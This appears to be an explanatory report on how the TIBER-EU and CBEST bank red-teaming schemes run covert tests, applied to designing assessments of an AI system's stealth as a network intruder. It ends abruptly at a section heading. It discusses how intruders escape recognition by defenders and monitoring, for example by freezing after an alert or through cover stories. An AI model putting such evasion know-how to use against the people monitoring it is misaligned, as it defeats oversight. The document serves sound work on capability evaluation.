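# Measuring intruder stealth: what AI capability assessments can learn from TIBER-EU and CBEST red teaming

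## How TIBER-EU and CBEST tests work

In threat-led penetration testing (TLPT), hired attackers break into an organisation's live systems while imitating real threat actors, chosen using intelligence about that organisation. Financial regulators in Europe use it to test banks, payment systems, trading venues and insurers. The Bank of England and its fellow regulators run the UK scheme, CBEST. The EU scheme, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming), comes from the European Central Bank (ECB), and national authorities apply it. In both schemes, the defenders of the organisation's network do not know that a test is running.

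That last feature is why the schemes interest people who assess AI systems. Testing whether an AI model can break into a network unnoticed, and not just whether it can break in, requires a defender who might notice. Banks and their regulators have been running tests with such defenders for more than a decade.

### Why regulators went beyond ordinary penetration tests

An ordinary penetration test looks for flaws in a system, such as an unpatched server or a badly configured database. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) argues for going further because these tests often examine one system in isolation and so miss how a targeted attack would unfold across a whole institution, including its staff and procedures. A real intruder might trick an employee into giving up a password, use that account to reach a second machine, wait, and only then approach the payment system. A test of the payment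 system alone would miss the steps that led there. If the security staff know that testers are at work, the test also reveals little about whether they would have spotted a real intruder.

The UK regulators have a further reason to use scenarios that start with a malicious insider or a compromised supplier, which Andrew Nye singles out in his foreword to the 2024 edition of the Bank of England's implementation guide, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. These scenarios test the controls inside the network, where defences may be thinner than at the perimeter.

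CBEST still calls its attack stage "penetration testing" and its red team (the hired testers who play the intruder) the "penetration testing service provider". These names can mislead newcomers because they come from an older practice, whereas CBEST tests are threat-led.

### Which documents bind and which guide

CBEST came first, in 2014. The ECB published TIBER-EU in May 2018 to keep member states from building incompatible schemes, and revised it in January 2025. National authorities adopt it under local names, such as TIBER-DE in Germany and TIBER-NL in the Netherlands, and may add features as long as they keep the mandatory core. A UK sister scheme, STAR-FS, followed in 2024.

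Authorities can choose whether to adopt TIBER-EU, but EU law requires some financial firms to undergo TLPT. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied since 17 January 2025. Its Articles 26 and 27 require firms selected by their authority to be tested at least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), published in the Official Journal on 18 June 2025, sets technical standards for selecting the firms and conducting each phase of a test.

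The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* explains how the law and TIBER-EU fit together for the large banks that the ECB supervises directly. Global systemically important banks must test, as must "other systemically important institutions", meaning those whose failure would damage the wider system. The ECB can add banks to that list or remove them. DORA and the Delegated Regulation are law and set out what a test must achieve. TIBER-EU is non-binding guidance on how to achieve it, and the law prevails where the two differ. They should not differ much, since the legislators told the drafters of the technical standards to follow TIBER-EU.

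TIBER-EU marks some of its requirements "mandatory", meaning that a test must meet them to count as a TIBER-EU test. If a bank doesn't meet them, the authority can withhold the attestation, a certificate that lets authorities in other countries accept the test as valid. The Bank of England describes its CBEST guide as a framework rather than a detailed method, and sets minimum criteria that an assessment must meet to be called a CBEST. A UK firm usually undergoes a CBEST because its regulator has asked for one in the normal cycle of supervision. The firm may also volunteer, or the regulator may ask for one after an incident.

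### Who takes part

The control team is the small group of people inside the bank who know about the test and manage it. CBEST calls it the control group, and TIBER-EU called it the white team before 2025. Its members sit near the top of the bank's chain for reporting security incidents, so they can learn what the defenders have found and stop staff from reporting the simulated break-in to the police. They can also halt the attack if it threatens to damage a live system.

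The defenders are called the blue team. In TIBER-EU, the blue team includes all staff of the bank and its outside suppliers who are not on the control team and do not know about the test. A clerk who reports an odd email is part of it, and so is an analyst in the security operations centre, which watches the network for signs of attack. The test is kept secret from the blue team until the attack phase ends.

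Two outside firms supply the attack. A threat intelligence provider works out who might target the bank and how, and the red team carries out the intrusion. Under TIBER-EU, the intelligence provider must always come from outside. A bank may use its own staff as the red team only in exceptional cases and with official approval, and the largest banks may not do so at all. The ECB's stated reason is that internal testers know what their employer can detect. In CBEST, both providers need accreditation from the Bank of England.

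The last role is the test manager, the authority's official who oversees a TIBER-EU test. The test manager approves the attack plan and any change to it, and can declare the test invalid, but does not run the test and is not responsible for its outcome. In CBEST, a regulatory team of supervisors and cyber specialists oversees the test. The regulator also has more control at the start, because it names the business services that the firm must test.

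### Scope, flags and the choice of intruder

A TIBER-EU test begins with a written notification, after which the bank has up to six months to form its control team, hire the two providers and settle the scope. The scope starts from "critical or important functions", meaning those whose disruption would materially harm the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with its licence terms. The ECB suggests no more than ten. The control team lists the systems that support each function and sets at least one flag for every system in scope. A flag is an agreed target whose capture shows that the intruder reached a stage or objective, which might be the ability to read confidential records, alter a payment file or take a service down. The red team may use any part of the bank's network as an entry point or stepping stone to a flag.

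The threat intelligence provider then studies the bank as a target, looking for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, vulnerable software and careless posts by employees. It also studies the motives, aims and usual methods of the actors who might attack. From this research it builds a long list of scenarios. The leader of the control team selects at least three after consulting the provider, the test manager and the red team, which judges what is feasible. The scenarios in the final intelligence report must concern the actors who pose the most severe threat. Together they must include an attack on the availability of a service, one on the integrity of data and one on the confidentiality of information.

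The parties to a test therefore start from evidence and then negotiate which intruder to imitate. For CBEST, the Bank of England wants them to base this choice on what is probable rather than theoretically possible, and requires them always to discuss malicious insiders and supply-chain attacks.

Red teams also imitate real attackers more loosely than the phrase "threat-led" suggests. The ECB asks them to combine the techniques of several relevant actors instead of replaying a past attack, and to improvise when blocked. The intelligence report supplies the motive and objective, but the testers choose much of the method. Two banks that nominally faced the same criminal group may therefore have faced rather different intruders, which matters when comparing their detection records.

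TIBER-EU allows one formal exception to the rule that scenarios must rest on intelligence. At most one of the three selected scenarios may be a "Scenario X", in which the provider can include techniques that experts expect but nobody has yet seen in a real attack, or pursue a line of attack that matters to the bank although no known actor has taken it. An ordinary scenario can also become a Scenario X during the attack if the test manager, the control team and the red team all agree. Scenario X is the obvious place in the existing framework for a novel kind of intruder, including an AI system, but it is a narrow one because the other scenarios must still resemble known attackers.

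Real attackers may spend months preparing and ignore the law. The hired providers can do neither, so the bank partly compensates by giving them information, such as a technical overview of the systems in scope. Testers call this a "grey box" approach, as opposed to a "black box" test, in which the attacker starts with no information. The ECB limits this help to information that an advanced attacker with more time, and no legal or ethical scruples, could have found.

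### The attack: in, through and out

The red team turns the scenarios into a test plan. It contains the flags, the expected route to each, the forbidden techniques and the points at which the team may need a leg-up, which is access or information that the control team gives to a red team that cannot advance on its own. The plan also divides the schedule of every scenario into three stages:

- **In:** the red team enters the bank's systems, for instance through a deceptive email.
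- **Through:** it moves from the first machine towards the systems that matter, collecting further access as it goes.
- **Out:** it acts on its objective, by copying data or preparing a false payment, and then withdraws.

The ECB requires the red team to consider how likely each scenario is to reveal the test when deciding what order to run them in. A noisy attack in the second week could leave the defenders watchful for the remaining ten weeks, so a quieter scenario run later would face a more alert defence than the bank normally has.

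CBEST plans describe each step in more detail. For each step in the "kill chain", the industry's name for the sequence of steps in an attack, the Bank of England asks the red team to set out the prerequisites, the flag, the expected result, the conditions for requesting help and the likely timing. This format is better for measuring an intruder because the red team defines success before anyone knows the outcome.

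TIBER-EU then allots at least 12 weeks to active testing. The red team may run its scenarios in parallel or one after another, but it must take each one through all three stages. It logs every action and reports to the control team and the test manager at least weekly. If one route to a flag fails, the testers may look for another, but changes to the plan itself need approval from both the control team and the test manager.

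When the attack phase is over, the leader of the control team tells the blue team about the test. The red and blue teams each write a report, then meet for a replay exercise, in which they go through the attack step by step. Purple teaming follows, in which they cooperate openly on questions the attack left unanswered. The bank writes a summary and a plan for repairs, and the authority issues its attestation. In CBEST, the red team also assesses the firm's detection and response before the regulator calls the parties to a review workshop. Supervisors then monitor the repairs for six to twelve months, or longer.

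The two timetables compare as follows.

| Stage | TIBER-EU | CBEST (indicative) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation and scope | Up to 6 months | About 6 weeks |
| Threat intelligence | 4 to 6 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| Test plan | 2 to 3 weeks | Drafted during threat intelligence, finished in the testing phase |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | Part of a testing phase of about 14 weeks |
| Closure | 18 weeks, plus the test manager's review of the reports | About 4 weeks |

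The 14 weeks in CBEST cover the final planning, the assessment of the firm's defences and the review as well as the intrusion, so the British attack does not necessarily last longer than the 12 weeks in TIBER-EU. The Bank of England puts the average length of a whole CBEST project at around 9 to 12 months, but the indicative lengths of its phases add up to 34 weeks, or a little under eight months. Procurement probably accounts for some of the gap, since it takes much longer at some firms than others. A bank that used all the time TIBER-EU allows for preparation and closure would need more than a year.

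### No pass or fail, and no score for the intruder

Neither scheme gives a pass or fail. The ECB regards a test as a learning exercise and its results as a snapshot. The attestation includes the dates, the functions in scope and whether the providers met the required standards. It certifies that the parties ran the test properly, so a bank can receive one even if it noticed nothing for 12 weeks.

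The regulators built both schemes to learn about the bank, not to score the intruder. Red teams have to show their skill before they are hired, through certificates, references and accreditation. The scores CBEST generates grade the firm's threat intelligence and its ability to detect and respond. A test also normally pairs one red team with one bank, once. If the red team goes undetected, the result alone cannot show whether the team was unusually good or the defence unusually poor. Measuring an AI system's stealth therefore requires keeping the defence constant and changing the intruder.

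That also requires stricter vocabulary than the schemes provide. The ECB uses "detection" for different events. In the blue team's report, a detection is an attack action with a matching log entry. Elsewhere, it means that a staff member "irrevocably detects" the red team, so the test cannot continue without special measures. Three terms distinguish these events.

An **alert** is a signal from a tool or a person that something may be wrong, whether or not anyone acts on it. **Recognition** is the point when the defenders conclude that an intrusion is under way. **Stealth** is the extent to which an intruder's actions escape recognition by a stated defence under stated conditions.

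Suppose a red team copies a file of passwords on a Monday night. A monitoring tool raises an alert within a minute, but the analyst on duty mistakes it for routine maintenance and closes it. On Friday a colleague connects the alert with a strange login and declares an incident. The bank detected the intruder within a minute if an alert counts as detection, but took four days if detection requires someone to recognize the intrusion. The red team could have been moving through the network for all of that time. A bank with a more experienced analyst on the Monday shift might have recognized the same action that night, so a claim about an intruder's stealth means little without a description of the defenders' tools, staff and working hours.

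## Keeping the defenders unaware of the test

The analyst who closed Monday night's alert as routine maintenance chose the likeliest explanation. Most odd activity on a large network has an innocent cause, and an analyst who declared an incident every time would have time for little else. If a colleague had mentioned that a red team was at work that week, the analyst would have been much more suspicious of the same alert.

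Analysts who know about a red team test will interpret the same alert differently. Suppose, for illustration, that a strange login is 100 times more likely during an intrusion than at other times. On an ordinary night, an analyst might start from a 1 in 10,000 chance that an intruder is present. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, raises that chance to about 1% after the login, so closing the alert is defensible. An analyst who knows about the test might start from 1 in 10, and the same login would raise the chance to about 92%, so ignoring it would be careless. Knowing about the test therefore makes the intruder look clumsier, even though the tools and evidence are the same.

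Forewarning can also make defenders slower. People who think an intruder is a hired tester have less reason to work through the night, and they may dismiss a real attack as part of the exercise. Assessors therefore can't correct the results of a leaked test by lowering the bank's detection score by a fixed amount, because they don't know whether the leak raised or lowered it.

Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), banks should tell no one outside the control team about the test. The European Commission's *Article 4 Organisational arrangements for financial entities* (2025), part of the Delegated Regulation on testing, supports this rule by requiring firms to share information about a planned or ongoing test only with people who need to know.

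### Who may know

In a TIBER-EU test, the bank's control team starts with only its lead, who chooses the other members once the authority has approved the first project documents. The ECB wants the team to be as small as possible while still having the skills to manage a test, a working knowledge of the bank and the authority to take critical decisions. The team usually consists of the lead, a deputy, a few experts on the systems in scope and an executive, such as the chief operating officer. The ECB advises banks to pick experts with the broadest knowledge, since one of them can replace several specialists. In CBEST, the Bank of England usually expects one expert for each system under test.

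The control team lead can come from outside the bank, but not from the firm that supplies the intelligence or the red team for the same test. The control team must also work separately from both providers and from the defenders.

The test manager must validate the membership of a TIBER-EU control team and every change to it, so a bank cannot quietly enlarge the group later. CBEST firms likewise need the regulator's approval to add or remove anyone. Requiring approval for removals is sensible too, since people who leave the group still know about the test.

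Even so, people outside the control team also know about a test. The ECB expects the bank's management body to approve the scope, and the control team must keep that body informed of progress and risks. Lawyers and procurement staff may need an outline of the project, and the bank can ask them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Staff at the authority and the two providers also know. Firms tested under CBEST put the work out to tender, so unsuccessful bidders may also learn that a test is coming.

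### Why senior people hold the secret

In a typical bank, an analyst who suspects a break-in tells a shift leader, and the report then goes up to the head of incident response and on to an executive, who may call the regulator or the police. A control team member near the top of that chain hears about the incident before anyone outside the bank does. Someone lower down might hear sooner but would lack the authority to stop the call. Control team members are not usually part of the blue team, so the ECB requires the bank to give them a way to learn what the defenders are doing.

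The drawback is that the people at the top of the chain know about the test. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS UK Implementation Guide*, which covers the sister scheme for a wider set of firms, excludes control group members from the scope. An executive who knows that the attack is simulated cannot show how they would handle a real one. These tests therefore give better evidence about analysts and ordinary employees than about the few people who would decide whether to disconnect a payment system. This is a bigger problem for measuring a bank's response than for measuring an intruder's stealth, because people lower in the chain are often the ones who recognize an intrusion.

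### Hiding the preparations

Both schemes give the bank a code name, which the Bank of England says should be unrelated to the organisation's real name. The code name is mainly meant to protect the bank if a document listing its weaknesses goes astray. It may also stop an employee who happens to see an invoice or calendar entry from understanding it, but limiting who joins the control team does much more to keep the defenders unaware.

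To keep a CBEST test hidden, the Bank of England also waits until the attack is over before assessors interview staff about the firm's threat intelligence and its detection of attacks. A sudden round of interviews beforehand would attract attention. The Bank also asks the intelligence provider to avoid direct contact with the firm's systems as far as possible, because the security operations centre might notice the research before the attack begins. Inside the firm, only the control group may see the final intelligence reports until the entire CBEST assessment ends.

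Urgent repairs are harder to hide. A red team may find a vulnerability too dangerous for the bank to leave open until the test ends. The ECB allows the control team to start repairs in close consultation with the test manager, provided that the repairs disturb the test and its confidentiality as little as possible. But an engineer who receives an urgent order to fix an obscure server may wonder where the order came from.

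### Telling the test from a real attack

Real criminals can attack a bank during a test. When an incident reaches the control team, its members have to find out whether the hired testers or a real intruder caused it, without revealing the test to the people who reported it.

Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), the red team gives the control team and the test manager a list of the servers, domain names and email addresses it will use, along with the hashes of its files. It does this before the attack starts, as far as possible at that stage. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. If a suspicious program on a bank computer has the same hash as one on the list, it is almost certainly the red team's program.

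Suppose the blue team reports that a computer in the accounts department is sending data to an unfamiliar domain. The control team checks whether the domain is on the list. If it is, the traffic probably belongs to the test, and the defenders can keep investigating without being told about it. If it isn't, the control team can ask the red team whether it has set up a new domain. If the red team says it hasn't, the bank may have a real intruder, and the control team lead can suspend the test after consulting the test manager.

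The list has gaps. Red teams improvise when they meet an obstacle, so a list from the first week may be out of date by the sixth. An intruder who uses stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on a machine may leave no distinctive file to list. Frequent contact with the testers helps fill these gaps, and the ECB recommends several meetings a week, ideally one a day, in addition to the weekly status report. The testers' log of their own actions is another check.

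A match shows only that one domain or file belongs to the red team. A real intruder could be active on the same network at the same time. The most dangerous mistake the control team can make is to attribute that intruder's actions to the test, because the intruder would then be left undisturbed.

The control team can give the test away just by checking on it. The ECB wants the red team to warn the control team against visiting certain domains, because a visit could alert the blue team. A control team member who suddenly asks an analyst for the hash of a suspicious file runs a similar risk, unless senior staff normally take an interest in such details.

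### When to let an escalation run

Once the control team knows that an incident belongs to the test, it must decide whether to let the defenders keep responding. The ECB wants escalations to run where possible, because the test also assesses how the bank responds. The control team should step in only to prevent an unwanted effect on the business or the involvement of outsiders who cannot take part. The ECB's examples are defenders shutting down critical servers to stop the attack, and incident reports to the supervisor or the police. In such cases, the control team lead should pause the test and resolve the matter while revealing as little as possible.

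Keeping the defenders unaware of a test is difficult when their response could disrupt live services. Suppose they want to disconnect a payment server at three in the afternoon. If the control team lets them, it will learn whether they could have contained the attack, but customers may be unable to pay their bills. If an executive tells them to leave the server running, payments continue, but the defenders may suspect a test, since there are few other good reasons to keep running a machine that they believe an intruder controls.

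Stepping in also limits the evidence, because the record will show that the defenders decided to disconnect the server and when, but not whether doing so would have worked. Statisticians call such an observation "censored" because measurement stopped before the outcome occurred. The ECB gives no numerical threshold for an unwanted business impact, so a cautious bank may step in earlier than a bold one, and comparing how long the two took to contain an attack would be misleading. Stepping in affects recognition times less, since defenders have normally recognized an intrusion before they propose to shut anything down. An evaluator would still need the time and content of every intervention to know which later observations to trust.

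### Leaks and flattering results

A test can leak by accident, but banks also have a motive to leak it deliberately. Although there is no pass mark, supervisors read the findings and follow up on the repairs. A manager who expects an embarrassing report could tip off the security operations centre or keep the weakest system out of the test.

The Bank of England requires CBEST providers to tell the regulator if they suspect a firm of warning system owners or its security operations centre about the test, excluding vulnerable or important systems from the scope, altering the final reports or pressing the provider for a positive outcome. If a provider manipulates the process or the results, the firm must report it to CREST, the industry body whose codes of conduct bind the providers. In STAR-FS, where firms manage the tests themselves, providers report suspicions about a firm to CREST instead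 of the regulator.

These duties are useful, but they require a supplier to report its own customer. A supplier could lose its accreditation by staying silent, but it has a reason not to look too closely if it wants more work from that customer. Suspicions are also hard to prove, because defenders who block a new domain within an hour may have been warned or may just be skilled.

In CBEST, the control group must tell the regulator immediately if it knows or suspects that secrecy has failed. In TIBER-EU, the test manager can invalidate a test whose secrecy is compromised, and the authority may withhold the attestation if the bank or its control team inappropriately tells the blue team about the test. The bank can still continue an invalidated test for its own benefit. These penalties discourage leaks, but they may also discourage a bank from admitting to one.

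The Bank of England's CBEST guide requires the control group to keep the test secret, but does not include secrecy in its list of minimum criteria. A leaked test therefore breaches the rules, but it is unclear from those criteria whether it still counts as a CBEST.

STAR-FS offers the most useful record of who knew about the test. Under the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Detection & Response Assessment Guide* (2024), the red team must give the name and position of everyone at the firm who knew, and the date each person found out. A separate question covers whether any detail reached the monitoring or incident response team, and if so, why. The dates matter most for measurement. If an analyst learned of the test on 10 March and raised the alarm on 12 March, the alarm is weak evidence about the intruder's stealth. Alarms from before 10 March may still be sound evidence, so a leak with a known date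 need not invalidate the whole test. However, the assessment is optional, and its answers depend on people at the firm being honest about what they knew.

### What secrecy cannot control

Defenders can guess that a test is under way even if nobody reveals it. The ECB expects the control team lead to spend 10 to 30 hours a week on the test during the attack phase, which lasts 14 or 15 weeks including planning, and each of the other members to spend 8 to 16. Colleagues may notice that several senior people have become busy with something they will not discuss. Once defenders find an intruder, they may well ask whether it is a red team, particularly if the last intruder they found was one.

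Defenders can also estimate when a test is likely, because TIBER-EU tests usually come three years apart and most CBESTs follow the supervisory cycle. If a defender knows only that a 12-week attack will fall somewhere in a three-year period, the chance that it is under way in a random week is 12 in 156, or about 8%. If two and a half years have passed without a test and the attack must fit into the remaining 26 weeks, the chance rises to 12 in 26, or about 46%. The defender still does not know which alerts come from the red team, but has good reason to be more suspicious than usual.

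A steady expectation of testing distorts results less than one that peaks just before the attack. Large banks regularly face both tests and real criminals, so some vigilance is normal for them, and a result obtained under it is a fair measure of their defenses. The same result would be a poor guide to a company that never expects a red team. Varying the interval between tests would make it harder for defenders to predict the next one.

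If a supplier runs a system in scope, the bank may also have to tell some of the supplier's staff about the test. The ECB suggests confidentially approaching a trusted contact and senior management there, after which a few employees can join the control team. The rest should remain unaware, but the bank has less control over what people say at another company than at its own. CBEST tests that imitate a malicious insider may require further help, since the Bank of England suggests involving staff or third parties and using real user profiles and live devices. This makes the attack more realistic and less likely to be detected because of something artificial, but more people have to know about the test.

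The schemes' guidance does not include figures on how often secrecy fails. The ECB concedes that such tests can be difficult to run in secret and that control team members may struggle to do their ordinary jobs without raising suspicion. The UK regulators could compile a failure rate for CBEST, because firms must report every known or suspected loss of secrecy to them, but it would miss any defender who guessed correctly and kept quiet. The STAR-FS questions would also miss such defenders, because they cover who was told about the test but not whether the defenders worked it out for themselves.

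## Helping a stalled intruder and continuing after detection

Even in a secret test, the red team may still be outside the bank's network after several weeks, or the defenders may catch it early. If the test ended there, the bank would learn little about how well it protects systems deeper in the network. TIBER-EU and CBEST therefore both let the control team help a stuck red team, and TIBER-EU also sets out ways to continue after the defenders have detected it. These interventions make the test more useful to the bank, but they change what the rest of the test can show about the intruder.

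### Why red teams need leg-ups

The European Commission allows a leg-up only when the red team has no other reasonable way to advance. An access leg-up might be a working employee account or a laptop already connected to the internal network. An information leg-up might be an explanation of how the bank's payment software approves a transfer.

According to the ECB, a red team might need a leg-up because it has run out of time, lacks knowledge of the business, or has been stopped by the bank's defenses. The bank can treat these cases alike because it wants the attack to continue in all of them, but anyone measuring stealth has to separate them. A team that ran out of time might have got in unnoticed with another month. A team that reaches the payment system but can't work out how to forge a payment knows too little about banking, which doesn't show how visible it was. If an analyst recognized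 the intrusion and closed the stolen account, the red team's stealth failed, but a new account lets the test continue as if the team hadn't been detected.

Red teams also need leg-ups because they must obey the law. A criminal gang could bribe a clerk for a password, but a red team can't, so the control team may supply the password instead.

### How the parties plan and approve a leg-up

The red team works out most leg-ups before the attack starts. For each one, the ECB wants the test plan to state what the help is, who is responsible for granting it and by when, and what procedure the parties must follow to use it. The control team then prepares the help so it can provide it promptly and without alarming colleagues.

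Suppose the plan gives the red team four weeks to get in through deceptive emails. If no employee has fallen for one by then, a named member of the control team provides an ordinary user account the following Monday, and the red team begins moving through the network. The control team has some discretion, because the ECB asks it to provide the planned leg-up at the deadline if it is necessary, and not to delay the test unduly. One bank may hand over the account at the deadline, while another gives the red team an extra week to get in without help.

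By approving the plan, the test manager also approves the leg-ups in it. Red teams often need help that nobody foresaw, so the European Commission lets the control team add or adapt leg-ups during the attack if the test manager agrees. The ECB is slightly stricter and expects both the control team and the test manager to approve every leg-up, planned or not.

The European Commission also requires the red team's report to list the leg-ups granted, and the bank's summary for the authority to list those used. It does not require a reason for each one. A reader can sometimes infer the reason from the failed attack paths, which the red team must also describe, but a path that failed for lack of time may look much like one that an analyst shut down.

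### De-chaining in CBEST

The Bank of England calls the same practice "de-chaining" or a "leg up". De-chaining lets the testers skip to a later step in the kill chain. The test plan lists the possible de-chaining actions and the conditions for requesting them. During the attack, the testers compare their progress with the plan and warn the control group when they are likely to need support. The regulator should agree to any de-chaining, and the testers note it in their report.

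CBEST's minimum criteria also allow de-chaining. The assessment must cover the processes and systems behind a business service from end to end, "with the exception of agreed de-chaining where required". A test can therefore count as a full CBEST even if the testers never broke through one of the defences. Completing a CBEST doesn't by itself show whether the red team got from the internet to the payment system or started halfway.

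The Bank of England also asks the parties to consider extending the exercise if the testers have not fully carried out the scenarios. An extension costs more than a leg-up, but it preserves the evidence about whether the intruder could have succeeded without help. At the review workshop, the testers give their opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and resources. This may help the firm imagine a more patient attacker, but it is weak evidence of stealth because it is a forecast by the team whose skill is in question.

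CBEST also has an unusual form of help for flaws found before the attack begins. If the intelligence provider discovers a major vulnerability during its research, the firm may repair it at once. The testers can then simulate the vulnerability during the attack, so that the early discovery doesn't put them at a disadvantage. This is a sensible way to learn what an attacker could have done with the flaw, but because the real flaw has been repaired, it doesn't show whether the defenders would have noticed someone exploiting it.

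### How grey-box information differs

Leg-ups are easy to confuse with the background information that a bank gives its providers at the start of a grey-box test. The same network diagram could be either, depending on when and why the red team receives it. Under TIBER-EU, leg-ups and background information differ as follows.

| | Grey-box information | Leg-up |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the attack | During the attack, when the red team is stuck |
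| Who decides | The bank, at its discretion | The control team, with the test manager's approval |
| Limits | What an advanced attacker with more time and no scruples could have found | No other reasonable way to advance; the control team chooses the form of help |
| Record | High-level description in the test plan | Test plan, red team's report and bank's summary |

In CBEST, the information goes first to the intelligence provider. The Bank of England suggests including the firm's internet addresses, details of recent attacks and the naming conventions for secret projects, which help the provider search for leaked data.

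Grey-box information probably distorts measurements of stealth less sharply than a leg-up does, but it is harder to correct for. An intruder who doesn't know a network's layout has to explore it, perhaps by probing hundreds of machines to see which respond, and defenders often look for this. A red team with a technical overview can go straight to the right server. The benefit is spread over the whole attack, so an assessor can't pick one point in the log and discount the results after it. The high-level note in the plan may not show how much exploration the red team skipped.

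The ECB justifies helping a stalled red team on the grounds that an advanced attacker could have obtained the same information eventually. This is a good reason to grant the knowledge, but it doesn't fully account for stealth. If the attacker could have learned the network's layout only by exploring from inside, the defenders would have had a chance to notice. A red team that is given the layout avoids that risk of detection.

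### What leg-ups do to evidence of stealth

After a leg-up, the results depend on access the intruder did not gain by itself. Suppose red teams carry out ten similar tests. In four, the team gets into the network unaided and unrecognized. In the other six, it fails to get in, and the control team gives it an account. Once inside, the team reaches its flag unrecognized in three of the four unaided tests and five of the six assisted ones.

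An assessor could report that intruders who already had access reached their flag unrecognized in eight tests out of ten. Intruders starting from the internet did so in only three out of ten, which is the chance of getting in (4 in 10) multiplied by the chance of getting from there to the flag (3 in 4). Both figures are useful, but the first would badly mislead a bank worried about outside attackers, and a bank worried about corrupt employees would learn little from the second.

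The assisted tests may not be a good guide to what happens after a real break-in, because testers who get a user account from the control team don't leave the traces of breaking in. An intruder who enters through a deceptive email leaves the email in somebody's inbox, an unfamiliar program on a computer and perhaps a connection to a strange domain. Defenders often recognize an intrusion by putting several such clues together, and the later clues are easier to explain away when the first is missing.

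This effect could be large. For the analyst in the previous section, a strange login raised the chance of an intruder from 1 in 10,000 to about 1%. Suppose she had already seen an unfamiliar program that was also 100 times more likely during an intrusion, and that the two clues are independent. Together they raise the chance to about 50%. She would close the alert if she had seen only the login but wake her manager if she had seen both, although the intruder logged in the same way. A leg-up that removes the earlier clue can therefore make the intruder's later actions look much stealthier than they would have been without it.

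Leg-ups can also bias the result in the other direction. By the time the control team hands over an account, the red team may have spent a month sending deceptive emails, some of which employees have reported. The defenders are then more watchful than they would have been if the first email had worked. The account may also attract attention if it is new and no manager requested it. Careful preparation by the control team can make the account less suspicious, but it can't undo the watchfulness caused by the failed emails.

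Banks where the red team needed a leg-up may also differ from those where it did not. A bank that kept the red team out for four weeks may have good defences throughout, or it may have spent its whole budget on the perimeter. Comparing assisted with unaided tests would therefore confuse the effect of the leg-up with the quality of the bank's defences. Evaluators of an AI system can separate the two more easily because they can run the same attack repeatedly.

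The deadline also produces a censored observation. If the control team grants access after four weeks, the record shows only that the red team would have needed longer than that to get in unaided. The deadline may also change the red team's behaviour. Testers who know they will soon be given an account have little reason to try something noisy, so they may look more cautious than an attacker who has to get in without help.

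The control team could restore some of the missing evidence by having one of its members open the red team's deceptive attachment on an ordinary work computer, so that the malicious program runs and leaves its usual traces. This wouldn't test whether an unsuspecting employee would have opened or reported the attachment, but it would give the defenders a realistic start to the later stages.

### When the defenders find the red team

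Defenders can detect an intruder without realizing it is a hired tester. If an analyst thinks she has caught a criminal gang, the control team can normally let her continue. The situation is harder to handle if she realizes she has caught a red team.

The ECB's TIBER-EU framework reserves special measures for cases where a staff member of the bank or a technology supplier "irrevocably detects" the red team. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) describes a similar threshold, detection that irreparably compromises the secrecy of the test, and adds that the defenders may notice some of the red team's actions without reaching that threshold. The European Commission's binding law omits the word "irrevocably". Whenever a staff member detects the testing activities, the control team must consult the testers and propose measures that would let the test continue in secret, and the test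 manager must validate those measures. The duty to propose measures therefore seems to begin with less serious detections than the framework suggests.

One such measure is a cover story, such as the ECB's example of telling the defenders that a local penetration test caused what they saw. This may satisfy the analysts and save the exercise, but it also gives them an innocent explanation for the next alert. If they then ignore the red team's move to another server, part of its apparent stealth is due to the control team's cover story. A sceptical analyst might instead start watching for a larger test.

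The control team can also tell the red team to freeze until the alarm subsides. The ECB stresses that the testers need different techniques ready for when they resume, because red teams often pause and then repeat the attack that the defenders just caught. A freeze is fairly realistic, since real intruders sometimes go quiet too, but the way the red team learns to stop is not. The control team can see what the defenders have found, whereas a real intruder may not know that anyone has noticed. An instruction to freeze therefore gives the red team valuable information, and an assessor should treat it much like a leg-up even if the parties don't record it as one.

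The defenders may also have reset passwords, blocked domains or written new rules for their monitoring tools by the time the red team resumes. If they catch a second attempt within an hour, that result is evidence about the improved defence, so an assessor shouldn't average it with the result of the first attempt.

### Suspension and limited purple teaming

Some situations are too dangerous to handle with a cover story. The European Commission allows the control team lead to suspend a test in exceptional circumstances that put data, assets or critical functions at risk at the bank, its technology suppliers or its counterparties, or in the wider financial sector. The ECB expects the lead to consult the test manager first. In CBEST, the Bank of England lets the control group order a temporary halt at any time for similar reasons.

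If a TIBER-EU test cannot otherwise continue, the parties may use limited purple teaming, in which the red and blue teams cooperate openly during the attack phase rather than after it. The authority must approve this beforehand. The control team must propose a specific scope and objectives, and the ECB wants the parties to agree on when the purple teaming starts and ends, how they will communicate, and how the defenders are expected to respond. The scenarios should also stay close to the original ones. The Bank of England's CBEST guide has no equivalent procedure.

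The ECB gives several examples of when limited purple teaming might be justified:

- The defenders have detected the red team in a way that destroys the secrecy of the test.
- The defenders, thinking the attack is real, are about to respond in a way that would disrupt critical functions.
- A real attack begins during the test, and the defenders need to know which activity belongs to the red team.
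- The control team cannot stop the defenders from escalating, and they have already involved outsiders such as the police. The parties should halt the test immediately in this case, before considering how to resume it.

The first example is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's Delegated Regulation, whose article on purple teaming requires exceptional circumstances that create a risk of damage or disruption. If an analyst works out that a test is under way and simply tells her manager, the test is no longer secret, but nothing is in danger. On a strict reading, the control team could not then use purple teaming and should look for a way to continue in secret. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, are looser and refer only to a last resort in exceptional circumstances. The difference may matter little in practice, because defenders who have found an intruder usually want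 to disconnect something, which risks disruption.

The ECB also allows purple teaming for one scenario while the others continue as covert attacks. This preserves more of the original test, but the same security operations centre probably monitors the systems in all the scenarios. Analysts who have just worked with the red team in one part of the network are likely to suspect it when they see unusual activity in another. The remaining scenarios are covert only if different people defend the systems involved or if the defenders believe that the whole test has finished.

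### Whether it is worth continuing

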